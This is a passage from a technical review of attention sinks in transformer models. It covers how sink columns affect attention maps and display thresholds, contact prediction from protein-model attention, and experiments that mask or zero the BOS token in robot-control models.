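
An appendix reports results without this protection. When the highest-scoring tokens were removed first, attention-based scores selected the sinks and the models collapsed at once, while contribution weights ranked the sinks lower and perplexity rose more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone conclude that attention wrongly identifies sinks as the most critical tokens. But their test treats a score as better if removing its top tokens does more damage, and removing the sinks did the most damage. Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, also failed early when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first, because most of the measures had ranked some of its sinks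 as unimportant. A low contribution weight is therefore poor evidence that the model can do without a token.

### A short vector that points the other way

In the same paper, Cunningham and Muça Cirone examined which of the three factors accounts for differences in contribution. Using LLaMA-3.1-8B and FineWeb-Edu, they fitted the contribution weights to each factor and to the product of each pair. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains. The product of all three factors would give an R² of 1 by definition.

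| Factors | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention × relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, attention is the best single predictor of influence, and attention and direction together explain most of the variation. For the first token, attention explains almost nothing, probably in part because it is high in most rows and so can't explain the differences between them. The results on GSM8K were nearly the same. The sink's column is therefore a much less reliable record of influence than the other columns.

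On average, the first token in the 8B model received 0.708 of the attention but had a contribution weight of only 0.142. In the 1B model, the figures were 0.632 and 0.243. Weight times length gave the 1B model's first token 0.147, so including direction raised its share, although according to the paper direction lowers it in every model. The published rows for the 3B and 8B models are identical in all three columns, so one of them may be a copying error.

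The first token's value vector also tends to point away from the others. Its cosine with the value vectors of later tokens was about −0.2 across layers, while later tokens had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink's vector serves to cancel uninformative contributions from other tokens. In their account, a query gives many tokens a small but non-zero weight, and these contributions add up because the tokens' values share a direction.

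They tested the idea by shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8B model, over 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank towards zero. The sink's value clearly matters to this model, so its column is unlikely to be simply empty. But shrinking the vector reduces both its length and its opposition, so the test cannot show that opposition is the reason. Changing the vector's direction while keeping its length would separate the two.

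A second piece of evidence is weaker. Short head outputs fell outside the cone of directions that contains 90 percent of the other tokens' values, but fell inside it once the sink was removed. This shift is close to guaranteed, because a weighted average of vectors in a narrow cone also lies in the cone.

### When the output is smallest

If the sink's value were zero, a head's output would shrink steadily as the sink took more attention, and would vanish at σ = 1. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in real heads it reaches its minimum earlier. Let m again be the renormalised average of the other tokens' values, with length κ, and let γ be the dot product of v_s and m. Squaring the length of the output gives

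‖o‖² = σ²‖v_s‖² + 2σ(1 − σ)γ + (1 − σ)²κ²

Within a head, κ and γ turned out to vary little from one query to another, so the output length depends mainly on σ. It is smallest at

σ = (κ² − γ) / (κ² − 2γ + ‖v_s‖²)

A hypothetical head with similar cosines shows the effect. Suppose every ordinary value vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with each of the others, and the sink's value vector has length 0.3 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. The average of many ordinary vectors is then only about 0.45 long, because they partly cancel.

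| Sink mass σ | Length of the others' part | Length of the sink's part | Length of the output | Sink's contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.01 |

The output is shortest at a sink mass of 0.63. Beyond that, it is mostly the sink's own vector and gets longer again. Between σ = 0.80 and σ = 0.98, the non-sink mass g falls tenfold while the output grows by about a third, so g no longer tracks the output's length. The sink's contribution weight also changes sign, from slightly negative to about 1. A positive average, like the 0.142 above, can therefore occur even when the sink opposes the other tokens.

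The evidence for opposition is the measured cosine. The early minimum shows that the sink's vector is long enough to matter, but it is not in itself a sign of opposition, because it would still come at 0.69 if the sink's vector in this example were at right angles to the others. The minimum would move to σ = 1 only if the sink's vector were short enough and pointed sufficiently in the same direction as m.

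### Suppression and broadcast

If a sink's value vector is not negligible, the head may be using it to send information to other tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes two functions that produce the same bright column in an attention map. In the first, a head suppresses its update by attending to a token whose value vector is near zero. In the second, which the paper calls broadcast, many queries attend to one token whose value vector is as long as any other token's, so they all receive roughly the same vector.

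A simple bound ties suppression to a short vector. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of each query's attention, no value vector is longer than V, and the head's output is never longer than δ. Then

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink receives at least 0.9 of a head's attention, the value vectors are no longer than 1 and the output is no longer than 0.05, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.17 long. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the sink can therefore have a near-zero output only if the sink's value vector is short. At moderate sink mass, such as half the attention, the sink's value vector can be as long as the others and cancel them completely by pointing the opposite way.

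Two measurements distinguish the functions. The first is the length of the sink's value vector compared with the others in the same head. The second is the stable rank of the head's updates to all tokens. Stable rank is the sum of the update matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A stable rank near 1 means that nearly all tokens received multiples of one vector, as expected under broadcast.

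In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers had values less than a fifth as long as the rest, which fits suppression. Sinks in deeper layers had values of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank of about 1. Adding registers, which are extra tokens meant to absorb surplus attention, moved most of the sink attention onto them, but both groups remained.

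Changing the sinks' values in pretrained vision models confirmed the division between suppression and broadcast sinks. Zeroing a suppression sink's value made little difference to the model's final image representations, while giving it an ordinary token's value disrupted them. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value changed the representations substantially. Replacing it with the value of a sink from a different image did much less harm, so most of what these heads broadcast did not depend on the image. A broadcast sink's column is therefore not empty, but it acts more like a fixed offset than a source of information about the image.

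The contrast is sharper in small models trained on artificial tasks. In one task, a single attention head had to leave some tokens unchanged and reset the others to zero. The tokens to be left unchanged put 99.3 percent of their attention on a sink whose value vector had length 0.063, compared with 7.87 for ordinary tokens. The results of three interventions, listed beneath the unmodified model's error, fit the error formulas for dropping and renormalising.

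| Change to the sink | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 |
| Value set to zero | 0.0187 |
| Column removed, row renormalised | 0.1439 |
| Value replaced with an ordinary token's | 0.5001 |

In the other task, a two-layer model had to copy the content of one token to every position. Both layers gave that token more than 90 percent of their attention, and zeroing its value in either layer ruined the result. The team then replaced the token's value with its value from a different input. In the second layer, the output change closely matched the change expected from replacing the copied content (a cosine of 0.94), but in the first layer the match was poor (0.16). So although both columns looked like sinks, only the second layer's column carried the content the model copied.

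The dividing lines are less clear in practice. In vision models they trained themselves, the team counted a token as a sink if at least 90 percent of queries gave it at least half their attention. They called a sink suppression-like if its value vector was at most 0.2 times the average length of the others in the head, and broadcast-like if it was at least 0.5 times that length. In the standard model, about a quarter of the sinks fell between the two limits. Adding an output gate removed the suppression sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. These counts come from one training run per design. If the pattern holds more widely, analysts should be most reluctant to delete the few sinks left in a gated model.

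All of these experiments used vision models or artificial tasks, so the proportions may differ in large language models. Some language models do have sinks in the middle range, between the first category and the second. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the average length of value vectors in two models that write text by filling in masked tokens over several passes. In LLaDA, the average was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens, a ratio of 0.31. In Dream, it was 3.15 for sinks and 7.79 for other tokens, a ratio of 0.40.

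### Sinks that label other tokens

A sink can also give tokens a tag that a later layer uses. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) call this "catch, tag, and release" in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*. The sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens, its value adds the same vector to each of them, and the tokens carry that tag into deeper layers.

They show with a two-layer model how this could work. The input is a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in the middle, and the task is to average the numbers after the separator. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is very large. In the first layer, each number after the separator has a score of s with it, much higher than its other scores, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The value matrix erases the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second, so the separator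 adds roughly (0, s) to each later number, which becomes roughly (x, s). Numbers before the separator cannot attend to it and keep a small second coordinate. The second layer attends only to tokens with a large second coordinate, so it averages the first coordinates of just the numbers after the separator.

In the first layer, the separator's column holds almost all the attention, and nothing else in that layer's map explains how the second layer tells the two groups of numbers apart. An analyst might well delete the column as noise, because the separator's value contains nothing about the numbers.

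The paper's abstract states that tasks like averaging "necessitate" the mechanism, but the theorem shows only that these particular weights solve the task, so other solutions may exist. The evidence from a real language model, Phi-3 Medium, is suggestive. In one head in layer 3, two sinks drew attention from different stretches of a prompt. The main directions of variation in the head's output grouped the tokens by the sink they had attended to, and a similar grouping appeared in layer 17. This similarity does not prove that layer 17 used the tag.

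In an attempt at a causal test, the researchers removed half the weights of Phi-3 Medium with three compression methods. One of these, OATS, preserves a simple (low-rank) component of each weight matrix that they link to sinks. All three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model came to outperform the others, while the SparseGPT model did not improve. The researchers argue that tags help the model keep the examples apart. But the compression methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so the result is weak evidence for that explanation.

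They apply the account to sinks that appear later in the text and depend on its content. They suspect the older explanations are right for the first token. An analyst who removes several columns should therefore check the columns of the later sinks separately.

### When dropping the column is justified

The relevant number for a single head is the length of the omitted vector divided by the length of the output:

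σ ‖v_s‖ / ‖o‖

This ratio is the relative error from dropping the column. If it is 0.05, the remaining weights and values reproduce the head's output to within 5 percent. In the example with an opposing BOS, it is 0.66. The ratio varies between queries, so an analyst should compute it for the queries in question. An average over all queries could hide the ones where the sink matters.

A short value vector does not by itself make the sink's column empty, because the sink's large weight multiplies it while small weights multiply the rest. The sink's contribution is longer than the other tokens' combined contribution whenever ‖v_s‖ / ‖m‖ exceeds (1 − σ) / σ. At a sink mass of 0.8, the two are equal when v_s is a quarter as long as m, and at 0.98 when it is about a fiftieth as long. The average m is usually shorter than a typical value vector, so comparing v_s with individual tokens' value vectors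 makes the sink look less important than it is.

A contribution weight near zero does not justify dropping the column either. Suppose the other tokens add up to (0.4, 0) and the sink adds (−0.2, 0.2). The output, (0.2, 0.2), is at right angles to the sink's part, so the sink's contribution weight is exactly zero. Yet dropping the column turns the output by 45 degrees and makes it 41 percent longer. The contribution weight's magnitude never exceeds the ratio above, so a large magnitude is a reason to keep the column. The weight's sign shows whether the sink reinforces or opposes the output.

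In a nearly idle head, the ratio can be close to 1 because the output is tiny and consists mostly of the sink's vector. Dividing σ ‖v_s‖ by the length of the whole layer's output shows whether the sink's contribution matters. If the result is small, the column can be removed, provided the map also shows that the rest of the row contributes little. Otherwise, swapping in the sink's value from other inputs helps distinguish a fixed offset from content specific to this input. A map meant to show what is particular to an input can reasonably omit a fixed offset, as long as the caption mentions the omission.

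Even a small ratio describes only one head, and many heads may each add a similar short vector. To claim that the model does not need the sink's content, an analyst has to set the sink's value to zero in the running model and measure what changes.

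## Thresholds, clipping and background subtraction in displayed maps

An analyst who cannot show that the sink's column is empty can leave it in the map and make it less visually dominant. A colour scale can do this without changing the saved weights, so anyone who has them can still calculate ratios, row sums and the non-sink mass. Thresholding, clipping and background subtraction replace the weights with other numbers. Maps made in these different ways can look much the same, so a caption should name the operation and its limit.

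### Changing only the colours

A capped colour scale gives the same darkest shade to every weight above a chosen limit. For example, a row might have a weight of 0.90 on the sink and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on three other tokens. With the limit at 0.10, the three small weights spread over much of the scale, and a reader can see that the first is twice the second. But the reader cannot tell whether the sink has 0.90 or 0.10, so they cannot add up the row. If two tokens exceed the limit, the map doesn't show which has the larger weight.

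*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* caps the scale of one attention map from a robot-control model, averaged over the heads of layer 2. The columns cover BOS, the image, the instruction and the tokens for the robot's next movements, in that order, and the scale stops at the highest value among the movement tokens. This suits a study of the movement tokens, but readers can't tell from the map how much more attention BOS receives.

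A contrast slider that multiplies every brightness by the same factor lets the reader change the attention value at which the display reaches full brightness. Ruiz (2025), in *Drilling Down into Multimodal Attention*, added such a slider to a viewer that overlays attention on an image, and used it on PaliGemma2, a vision–language model. At normal contrast, the image appeared to receive almost no attention, even though the model had to use it to answer the question. The text tokens attended mostly to BOS in the middle layers. Raising the contrast showed that BOS attended fairly evenly to many image tokens.

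The faint cells matter because there are many of them. If each of 256 image tokens receives 0.002, every cell is close to white, yet together they hold 0.51 of the attention. Ruiz therefore added up the weights by region, over 1,000 pairs of images and questions. Text tokens attended to BOS at least as much as to all the image tokens combined. He suggests that BOS is a "broker" that collects visual information and passes it to the text, but says only a causal intervention can confirm this. If he is right, an analyst who deleted the BOS column would remove the main route from the image to the answer.

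On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios between weights appear as equal steps of colour. The weights keep their order, and a reader can compare ratios across the whole row, including the sink. Row sums are hard to judge because adding logarithms multiplies the weights. The scale also uses much of the colour range for tiny weights, so the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 looks as large as the step from 0.1 to 1.

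Plotting the scores from before the softmax has a similar effect. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) shows them for GPT-2 with and without a BOS token, averaged over all heads. The logarithm of a weight is its score minus the logarithm of the row's softmax denominator:

log α_ij = s_ij − log Z_i

Within one row of one head, differences between scores are therefore differences between the logarithms of the weights. Z_i varies between rows, so the same colour can stand for very different weights. Averaging logarithms over heads also gives a different result from averaging weights. If one head gives a token 0.90 and another gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.03.

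### Changing the numbers

The table shows five edits to the row from the capped-scale example. The last edit subtracts each column's average over all queries, using made-up averages of (0.88, 0.03, 0.05, 0.04).

| Edit | Result | Order | Ratios | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set weights below 0.05 to zero | (0.90, 0.06, 0, 0) | Survives, with ties at zero | Survive among the tokens kept | 0.96 |
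| Set weights above 0.10 to zero | (0, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | The sink falls from first to last | Survive among the tokens kept | 0.10 |
| Cap at 0.10 | (0.10, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | Survives, unless several tokens reach the cap | Survive below the cap | 0.20 |
| Cap at 0.10, then renormalise | (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) | Survives, unless several tokens reach the cap | Survive below the cap | 1 |
| Subtract column averages | (0.02, 0.03, −0.02, −0.03) | Changes | Lost | 0 |

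Capping and renormalising keeps the last three weights in the proportions 6 to 3 to 1, but reduces the sink's lead over the second token from 15 times to 1.67 times. Nothing in the finished row tells a reader that the sink once held nine tenths of the attention. A reader who knows the cap c can still recover this. If only the sink exceeded the cap, its new weight is w = c / (c + g), where g is the non-sink mass, so

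g = c (1 − w) / w

In the example, this gives 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.50 = 0.10, the correct non-sink mass. Plain renormalising would have lost it.

A cap chosen to reduce sinks can distort rows without a sink more than rows with one. The nearly idle row from earlier, with 0.98 on the sink and 0.012, 0.005 and 0.003 elsewhere, becomes (0.83, 0.10, 0.04, 0.03) when capped at 0.10 and renormalized, and still shows its pattern. In the active row, (0.20, 0.48, 0.20, 0.12), all four weights exceed the cap, so each becomes 0.25 and the more active head appears to have no preference.

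An upper threshold is harsher, since it would blank the active row completely. It does not distinguish a sink from a token that the head attends to strongly for good reason. In a map of an image, it may erase the object the question is about. A head that nearly always attends to the previous token would lose its whole pattern.

A lower threshold hides weights below a cutoff, which removes faint connections but leaves the sink in place. It can hide a head that spreads its attention widely, because an even share in a text of 1,000 tokens is only 0.001. It also limits how many connections each row of the map can show. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most three can exceed 0.3 and at most nine can exceed 0.1.

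### How visualisation tools treat sinks

Early viewers mostly displayed sinks unaltered. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) shows a grid of thumbnails, one per head, in which many GPT-2 heads place all their attention on the first token. The paper interprets this as a null pattern that occurs when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, and suggests giving models a dedicated null position. Even if this didn't improve performance, it would separate default attention from attention that a head really directs at the first word. The learned sink in GPT-OSS now serves a similar function.

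AttentionViz lets users hide the lines to special tokens. It is the clearest option for readers who want to see both versions, because switching the lines back on shows how much attention the view without them left out.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic tool for exploring attention heads over a large collection of texts. The tool colours each token by the largest attention weight it gives to any position, and sorts examples by their maximum weight. Pressing a key switches the colour to the largest weight each token receives. The description of the colouring makes no exception for the first token. Unless someone removes BOS when preparing the data, nearly every token will be dark for a head that usually attends to BOS, and examples where the head attends elsewhere will be hard to find.

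Another view in HeadVis avoids much of this problem. It selects the token pairs with the highest product of attention weight and vector length, the measure that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, so a sink with a short enough value vector ranks low.

Luger and colleagues also show why to be careful with filters that hide unimportant-looking words. In one of their examples, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A filter for articles and other function words would have deleted the column for "a", even though its vector held something the head responded to.

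### Leaving out GPT-2's first token

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences to study how attention in GPT-2 small relates to grammar. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which they call null attention, because they judged it uninformative. Null attention made up 57 percent of the total on average and more than 97 percent in some heads.

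For most measures they left the remaining weights unchanged. To find how much attention a head gives to nouns, for example, they divided the sum of its weights on nouns by the sum of its weights on all tokens other than the first. A query that gave most of its attention to the first token therefore contributed little to the result. One head in layer 9 gave nouns 43 percent of its remaining attention, against an average of 21 percent over all heads.

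They also measured how much attention comes from each part of speech, and this measure depends entirely on the decision not to renormalise. Once the first column is gone, the weights in row i add up to the non-sink mass g_i. The share of attention that comes from punctuation is then

Σ g_i over punctuation marks / Σ g_i over all tokens

A head scores highly if its non-sink mass rises at punctuation marks, whichever other tokens receive it. The ten heads with the highest scores for punctuation were all in the last six layers, so these heads apparently become more active at punctuation. If Vig and Belinkov had renormalised first, every g_i would have been 1 and every head's score would have equalled the frequency of punctuation in the texts. They noticed nearly the same result in the first layers, where heads pay little attention to the first token.

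They renormalised only for entropy. They left out every query with more than 90 percent of its attention on the first token, so that the remaining attention from those queries would not have too much influence. This cutoff limits the rescaling factor to 10. The reported entropy therefore describes only the queries for which a head was at least slightly active, which is sensible as long as readers know about it.

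### Finding contacts in protein models

Protein models offer a better test of an edited map than language models do, because laboratories have measured protein structures against which the map can be checked. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Two amino acids that are far apart along the chain may be close together in the folded shape, and biologists usually call them a contact if they are within 8 angstroms (0.8 nanometres). Protein language models train on the sequences alone, with each amino acid as a token. If their attention links amino acids that are in contact, the maps contain information about the folded shape.

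In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) analysed attention in five models using 5,000 sequences. They excluded attention to the separator token, citing evidence that it acts as a "no-op", and to the classification token, which language modelling does not explicitly use. They then kept only weights above 0.3 and calculated the proportion that linked two amino acids in contact. They reported a head only if it had at least 100 weights above 0.3. Their picture of a folded protein instead hid weights below 0.1.

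In the best head of each model, between 44.5 and 63.2 percent of the strong connections were contacts, compared with 1.3 percent of all pairs. These results were checked against chance by correcting for the number of heads tested and by comparing them with results from models whose attention weights had been shuffled.

Vig and colleagues apply their threshold before any renormalisation, which keeps idle heads out of the count. If a query gives more than 0.7 of its attention to the separator, the other weights add up to less than 0.3 and none can pass the threshold. Renormalising first would let many of them through. The drawback is that a head that divides its attention evenly among ten contacts would contribute nothing. They also offer a version of the measure without a threshold.

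Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, used a different correction. They first made each head's map symmetric, because a contact has no direction, and then applied average product correction. Biologists had developed this method for tables of how strongly pairs of positions in a protein evolve together. Some positions score highly with almost every other position, and the correction removes this background:

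corrected F_ij = F_ij − F_i F_j / F

Here F_i is the sum of row i, F_j the sum of column j and F the sum of the whole table. The fraction is the value the pair would have if only the overall levels of its row and column mattered. Summing the formula over j gives F_i − F_i, so every row of the corrected table sums to zero, and so does every column. A negative entry means the pair has less attention than expected from its row and column sums.

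On an ordinary attention map, every row sums to 1 and F equals the number of rows, so F_i F_j / F is the average of column j. The correction is then the same as the last edit in the table above. A sink that receives exactly 0.90 from every query disappears. If its weight varies, the variation remains. The value of 0.02 in the example means only that this query attended to the sink slightly more than most queries did.

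Making the map symmetric first changes this. Suppose each of 100 tokens gives 0.90 of its attention to one sink and divides the rest equally among the others. Averaging the map with its mirror image turns the entries between the sink and other tokens into about 0.45. Subtracting the formula's background estimate of 0.25 leaves 0.20 for these entries, while entries between ordinary tokens end up slightly below zero, so the sink is still by far the brightest column. Anyone who applies the correction to a symmetric map should therefore remove marker tokens first. In the notation of Rao and colleagues, a protein of L amino acids has an L-by-L map, which has no rows or columns for markers.

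They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 20 proteins with known structures to combine the corrected maps of all 660 heads in ESM-1b, a protein model with 650 million parameters. The regression gave non-zero weights to 102 heads. For a protein of length L, they took the L highest-scoring pairs of positions at least 24 apart. On 14,842 test proteins, 41.1 percent of these pairs were contacts. Gremlin, an established method that compares related sequences, achieved 31.3 percent with the same sequences and 39.3 percent with a larger set.

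Current work still uses the correction but relies less on a fitted model. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) makes each map symmetric, applies average product correction and sets the diagonal to zero. It then ranks the heads by how well they find contacts in ten proteins with known structures and averages the maps of the best heads, usually ten. Rao and colleagues had already found that averaging ten heads works nearly as well as their regression, reaching 38.5 percent. Thorstenson also tested what the correction contributes and concludes that the gain over the best single head comes from averaging.

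He compared the average with the Categorical Jacobian, which replaces each amino acid with the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. To reduce the chance that the models had memorised the answers, he used 29 proteins published after the main model's training data, with no close relatives in a large sequence database. Among the L/2 highest-scoring pairs for each protein, the averaged maps from the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 were right 45.9 percent of the time and the Jacobian 36.9 percent. The Jacobian also needed about 19 runs of the model per amino acid, while the maps needed one.

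Both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points lower on these proteins than on an older benchmark. The new proteins may be harder, but some of the agreement in earlier studies probably came from proteins in the models' training data. The averaged maps also failed almost completely in two protein models that process sequences from left to right, so the recipe may not work in models built like GPT-2.

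### Information in the map and information the model uses

These results show that one can recover contacts from the attention maps, but they do not establish that the model uses the maps this way. Vig and colleagues describe their own analyses as "purely associative".

There is strong evidence that the attention maps contain the information. Although a regression with many parameters could learn about proteins from its training examples, 20 proteins are too few to teach it much, so it mostly learned which heads to use. When Rao and colleagues repeated the training with different single proteins, the regression still reached 35.6 percent on average, compared with 40.1 percent for different sets of 20.

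However, the model never computes the corrected map. The weights α_ij and α_ji multiply different value vectors and contribute to the outputs for different tokens, and the attention calculation never adds them. Later layers receive the heads' outputs but not the weights. A regression can also give a head a negative coefficient, and one head in ESM-1b was strong evidence for contacts between near neighbours and against contacts between distant amino acids.

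An attention map can match a known structure for an unrelated reason. In Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2, the head whose attention agreed best with grammatical relations attended to the previous token. Its agreement was 42 percent because 42 percent of neighbouring word pairs in their texts are grammatically related. Its pattern hardly varied between sentences, so it could score well without responding to grammar.

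The Categorical Jacobian comes closer than attention maps to measuring what the model uses, since it changes the input and records whether the output changes. Averaged attention maps that beat it are better at predicting contacts in real proteins, but they could still be a worse guide to the model's behaviour, because a model can depend on residue pairs that are not in contact and ignore some that are. The Jacobian does not identify the heads responsible either, so a researcher has to disable heads in the running model to find them.

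*RumiFold* (2026) reports an experiment that removed attention heads from Qwen, a text language model that its developers had trained to predict how proteins fold. They found 39 heads whose attention distinguishes contacts well. Removing the four best lowered the quality of the predicted structures by 0.16 on the lDDT scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well local distances match. Removing four random heads did not lower it. At least some heads with contact-like maps therefore contribute to the model's predictions.

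The result reversed when the team removed 32 or more heads. Removing the heads with the lowest contact scores then did at least as much damage as removing those with the highest. The low-scoring heads evidently do something else that folding depends on, and no contact map, corrected or not, would have identified them.

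## Removing the sink inside the running model

A renormalised row contains the weights that a head would use with its sink masked. Researchers have masked sinks in running models and made several related changes, and the outcome depends heavily on what they remove.

### What each intervention holds fixed

In the running model, score masking corresponds to renormalising, and value zeroing corresponds to dropping. Value replacement keeps the attention weights, as zeroing does, but replaces the sink's value vector with another vector, v′, usually the same sink's value vector from a different input. As before, σ is the sink mass, v_s is the sink's value vector, and m is the renormalised average of the other tokens' values.

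| Intervention | What stays the same in the edited head | Change in the head's output | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score masking | All value vectors, and the ratios among the other weights | σ(m − v_s) | Whether the model needs the option of attending to the sink |
| Value zeroing | All weights and all other values | −σ v_s | Whether the model needs the vector the sink supplies |
| Value replacement | All weights and all other values | σ(v′ − v_s) | Whether that vector carries anything specific to this input |
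| Deleting BOS from the input | Only the model's learned parameters | No simple formula | How the model copes with a text that lacks the marker |

The formulas are exact only in the first edited layer. That edit changes the inputs to later layers, so σ, m and v_s change there too.

Deleting BOS is the least specific of the four interventions. Every remaining token shifts one position earlier, the first word can now attend only to itself, and all the vectors in the model change from the first layer onward. A new sink may also form on that word, which would move the sink rather than remove it.

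In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran an early test of this kind on text classifiers built from recurrent and convolutional networks. They set chosen attention weights to zero, renormalised the rest and ran the classifier's output layer again. In models that attend to whole sentences, 84 to 90 percent of texts kept their predicted label whether they removed the sentence with the most attention or a random one. They edited only the final attention layer, so the change could not affect any later attention.

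They renormalised to keep the document's vector from shrinking towards zero, which never happened in training. The same reasoning counts against renormalising in a transformer head with a strong sink, where outputs near zero are normal.

### Editing BOS in a robot-control model

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* compares masking, zeroing and replacing the same token. The experiments use one trained version of π0.5, a model that plans a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The model refines random noise over ten steps into a plan of 50 actions, each represented by a token. The robot carries out the first five actions before the model makes a new plan. The edits apply to the 18 layers that produce the actions.

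BOS looks like a typical sink in these layers. In 12 of them, it receives more attention than all the image tokens combined, and more than all the instruction tokens combined. In every layer, its value vector is shorter than that of a typical image or instruction token. In layer 1, where BOS takes 78 percent of the attention, its value vector has length 0.73, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for instruction tokens.

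Even this column may not be empty. Weight multiplied by length is about 0.57 for BOS (0.78 × 0.73), at most about 0.69 for the instruction (0.112 × 6.19) and about 0.15 for the image (0.012 × 12.50). These estimates are rough because they combine averages over heads with median lengths, but they suggest that BOS is comparable to the instruction.

The team first measured how much each edit changed the planned actions, using 15 starting situations and the same random noise with and without the edit. They then ran 250 simulated episodes per condition, 50 for each of five household tasks such as closing a fridge or opening a drawer.

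| Edit to BOS | Median change in the planned actions | Successes out of 250 | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 107 | |
| Score masked | 0.036 | 116 | +3.6 (−1.5 to +8.7) |
| Value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 | +13.2 (+7.0 to +19.4) |
| Value replaced | 0.003 | 107 | 0.0 (−4.6 to +4.6) |

The change in the actions is a root-mean-square difference in the model's normalised units. Zeroing the BOS value changed the plan about 70 percent as much as starting from different random noise, which changed it by about 0.33 in a separate sample.

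Replacing the vector's direction, its length or both had almost no effect. The BOS value therefore acts as a nearly constant offset. The planned actions depend on its presence but hardly at all on which input it came from.

Surprisingly, zeroing changed the plans most and also raised the success rate. Successes at closing the fridge rose the most, from 19 to 33, while successes at moving objects stayed at 32. The vector strongly influences this model's behaviour but carries little information about the input, and its influence seems to be harmful on these tasks. If success had been the only measure and had not changed, BOS might have appeared to have no effect.

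The size of the gain is uncertain. In a second run, zeroing raised the total from 114 to 129 successes, a gain of 6.0 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 11.8 and a p-value of 0.058. Halving the value gave 128 successes. On five reversed tasks, such as opening the fridge instead of closing it, zeroing raised the total from 99 to 118. The uncertainty is partly due to the simulation, which does not repeat exactly. Two runs of the unedited model disagreed on 27 of the 250 episodes, because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and a tiny difference can change how the robot touches an object. The team therefore compares conditions only within a run.

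The team does not determine what caused the gain. When both versions succeeded in the second run, the one with a zeroed BOS value averaged 393 simulation steps and the original averaged 443. Because each episode has a time limit, faster movement might turn some timeouts into successes. Action size varied with the scale of the BOS value in this version of the model, but the team did not find that relation in another trained version. They do not present the gain as a general property of BOS.

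A smaller test on another robot-control model, SmolVLA, shows why replacement is useful alongside the other edits. SmolVLA has no BOS token, and the prompt token that receives the most attention describes the robot's current state. Masking that token or removing its value strongly changed the actions, and so did replacing its value with one from a different example. The token therefore carries information about the situation, although its bright column in the attention map could be mistaken for a sink. The test used only eight artificial cases and no complete episodes.

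### Changes in output and changes in success

The same study edited the first and last action tokens of π0.5, which earlier work had called sinks. Together they receive only 5.4 percent of the attention among action tokens, compared with the 4 percent they would receive if it were spread evenly, and their value vectors are of normal length. Masking both tokens or zeroing their value vectors changed the success rate by about 3 points, which is within the noise. Replacing their value vectors with those from three other starting situations lowered the success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 points.

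Replacing the values of two tokens near the start of the plan lowered success by 28.4 points, though it changed the five executed actions by only 0.006 on average. Two of the three replacements at the ends changed those actions more, by 0.016 and 0.017, but lowered success much less. The team points out a flaw in this comparison. The robot executes both early actions but never the last one in the plan, so the difference may depend on execution as well as position.

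A further experiment kept the total attention on the action tokens unchanged and varied only how each query divided it among them. Spreading it evenly cut successes on three tasks from 58 of 150 to 6. A fixed pattern that depended only on the distance between two action tokens gave 64, but on two other tasks it lowered successes from 57 to 35 of 100. For this model, the division of attention among ordinary tokens matters far more than whether the action tokens can attend to BOS.

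In image generators, too, the output can change without getting worse. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 3, in which image and text tokens attend to each other while the model turns noise into a picture. The sinks are not at the first position, so Wu and Summa looked for the token that received the most attention in each head at each step. In layer 12, this token received 9.5 percent of the attention on average.

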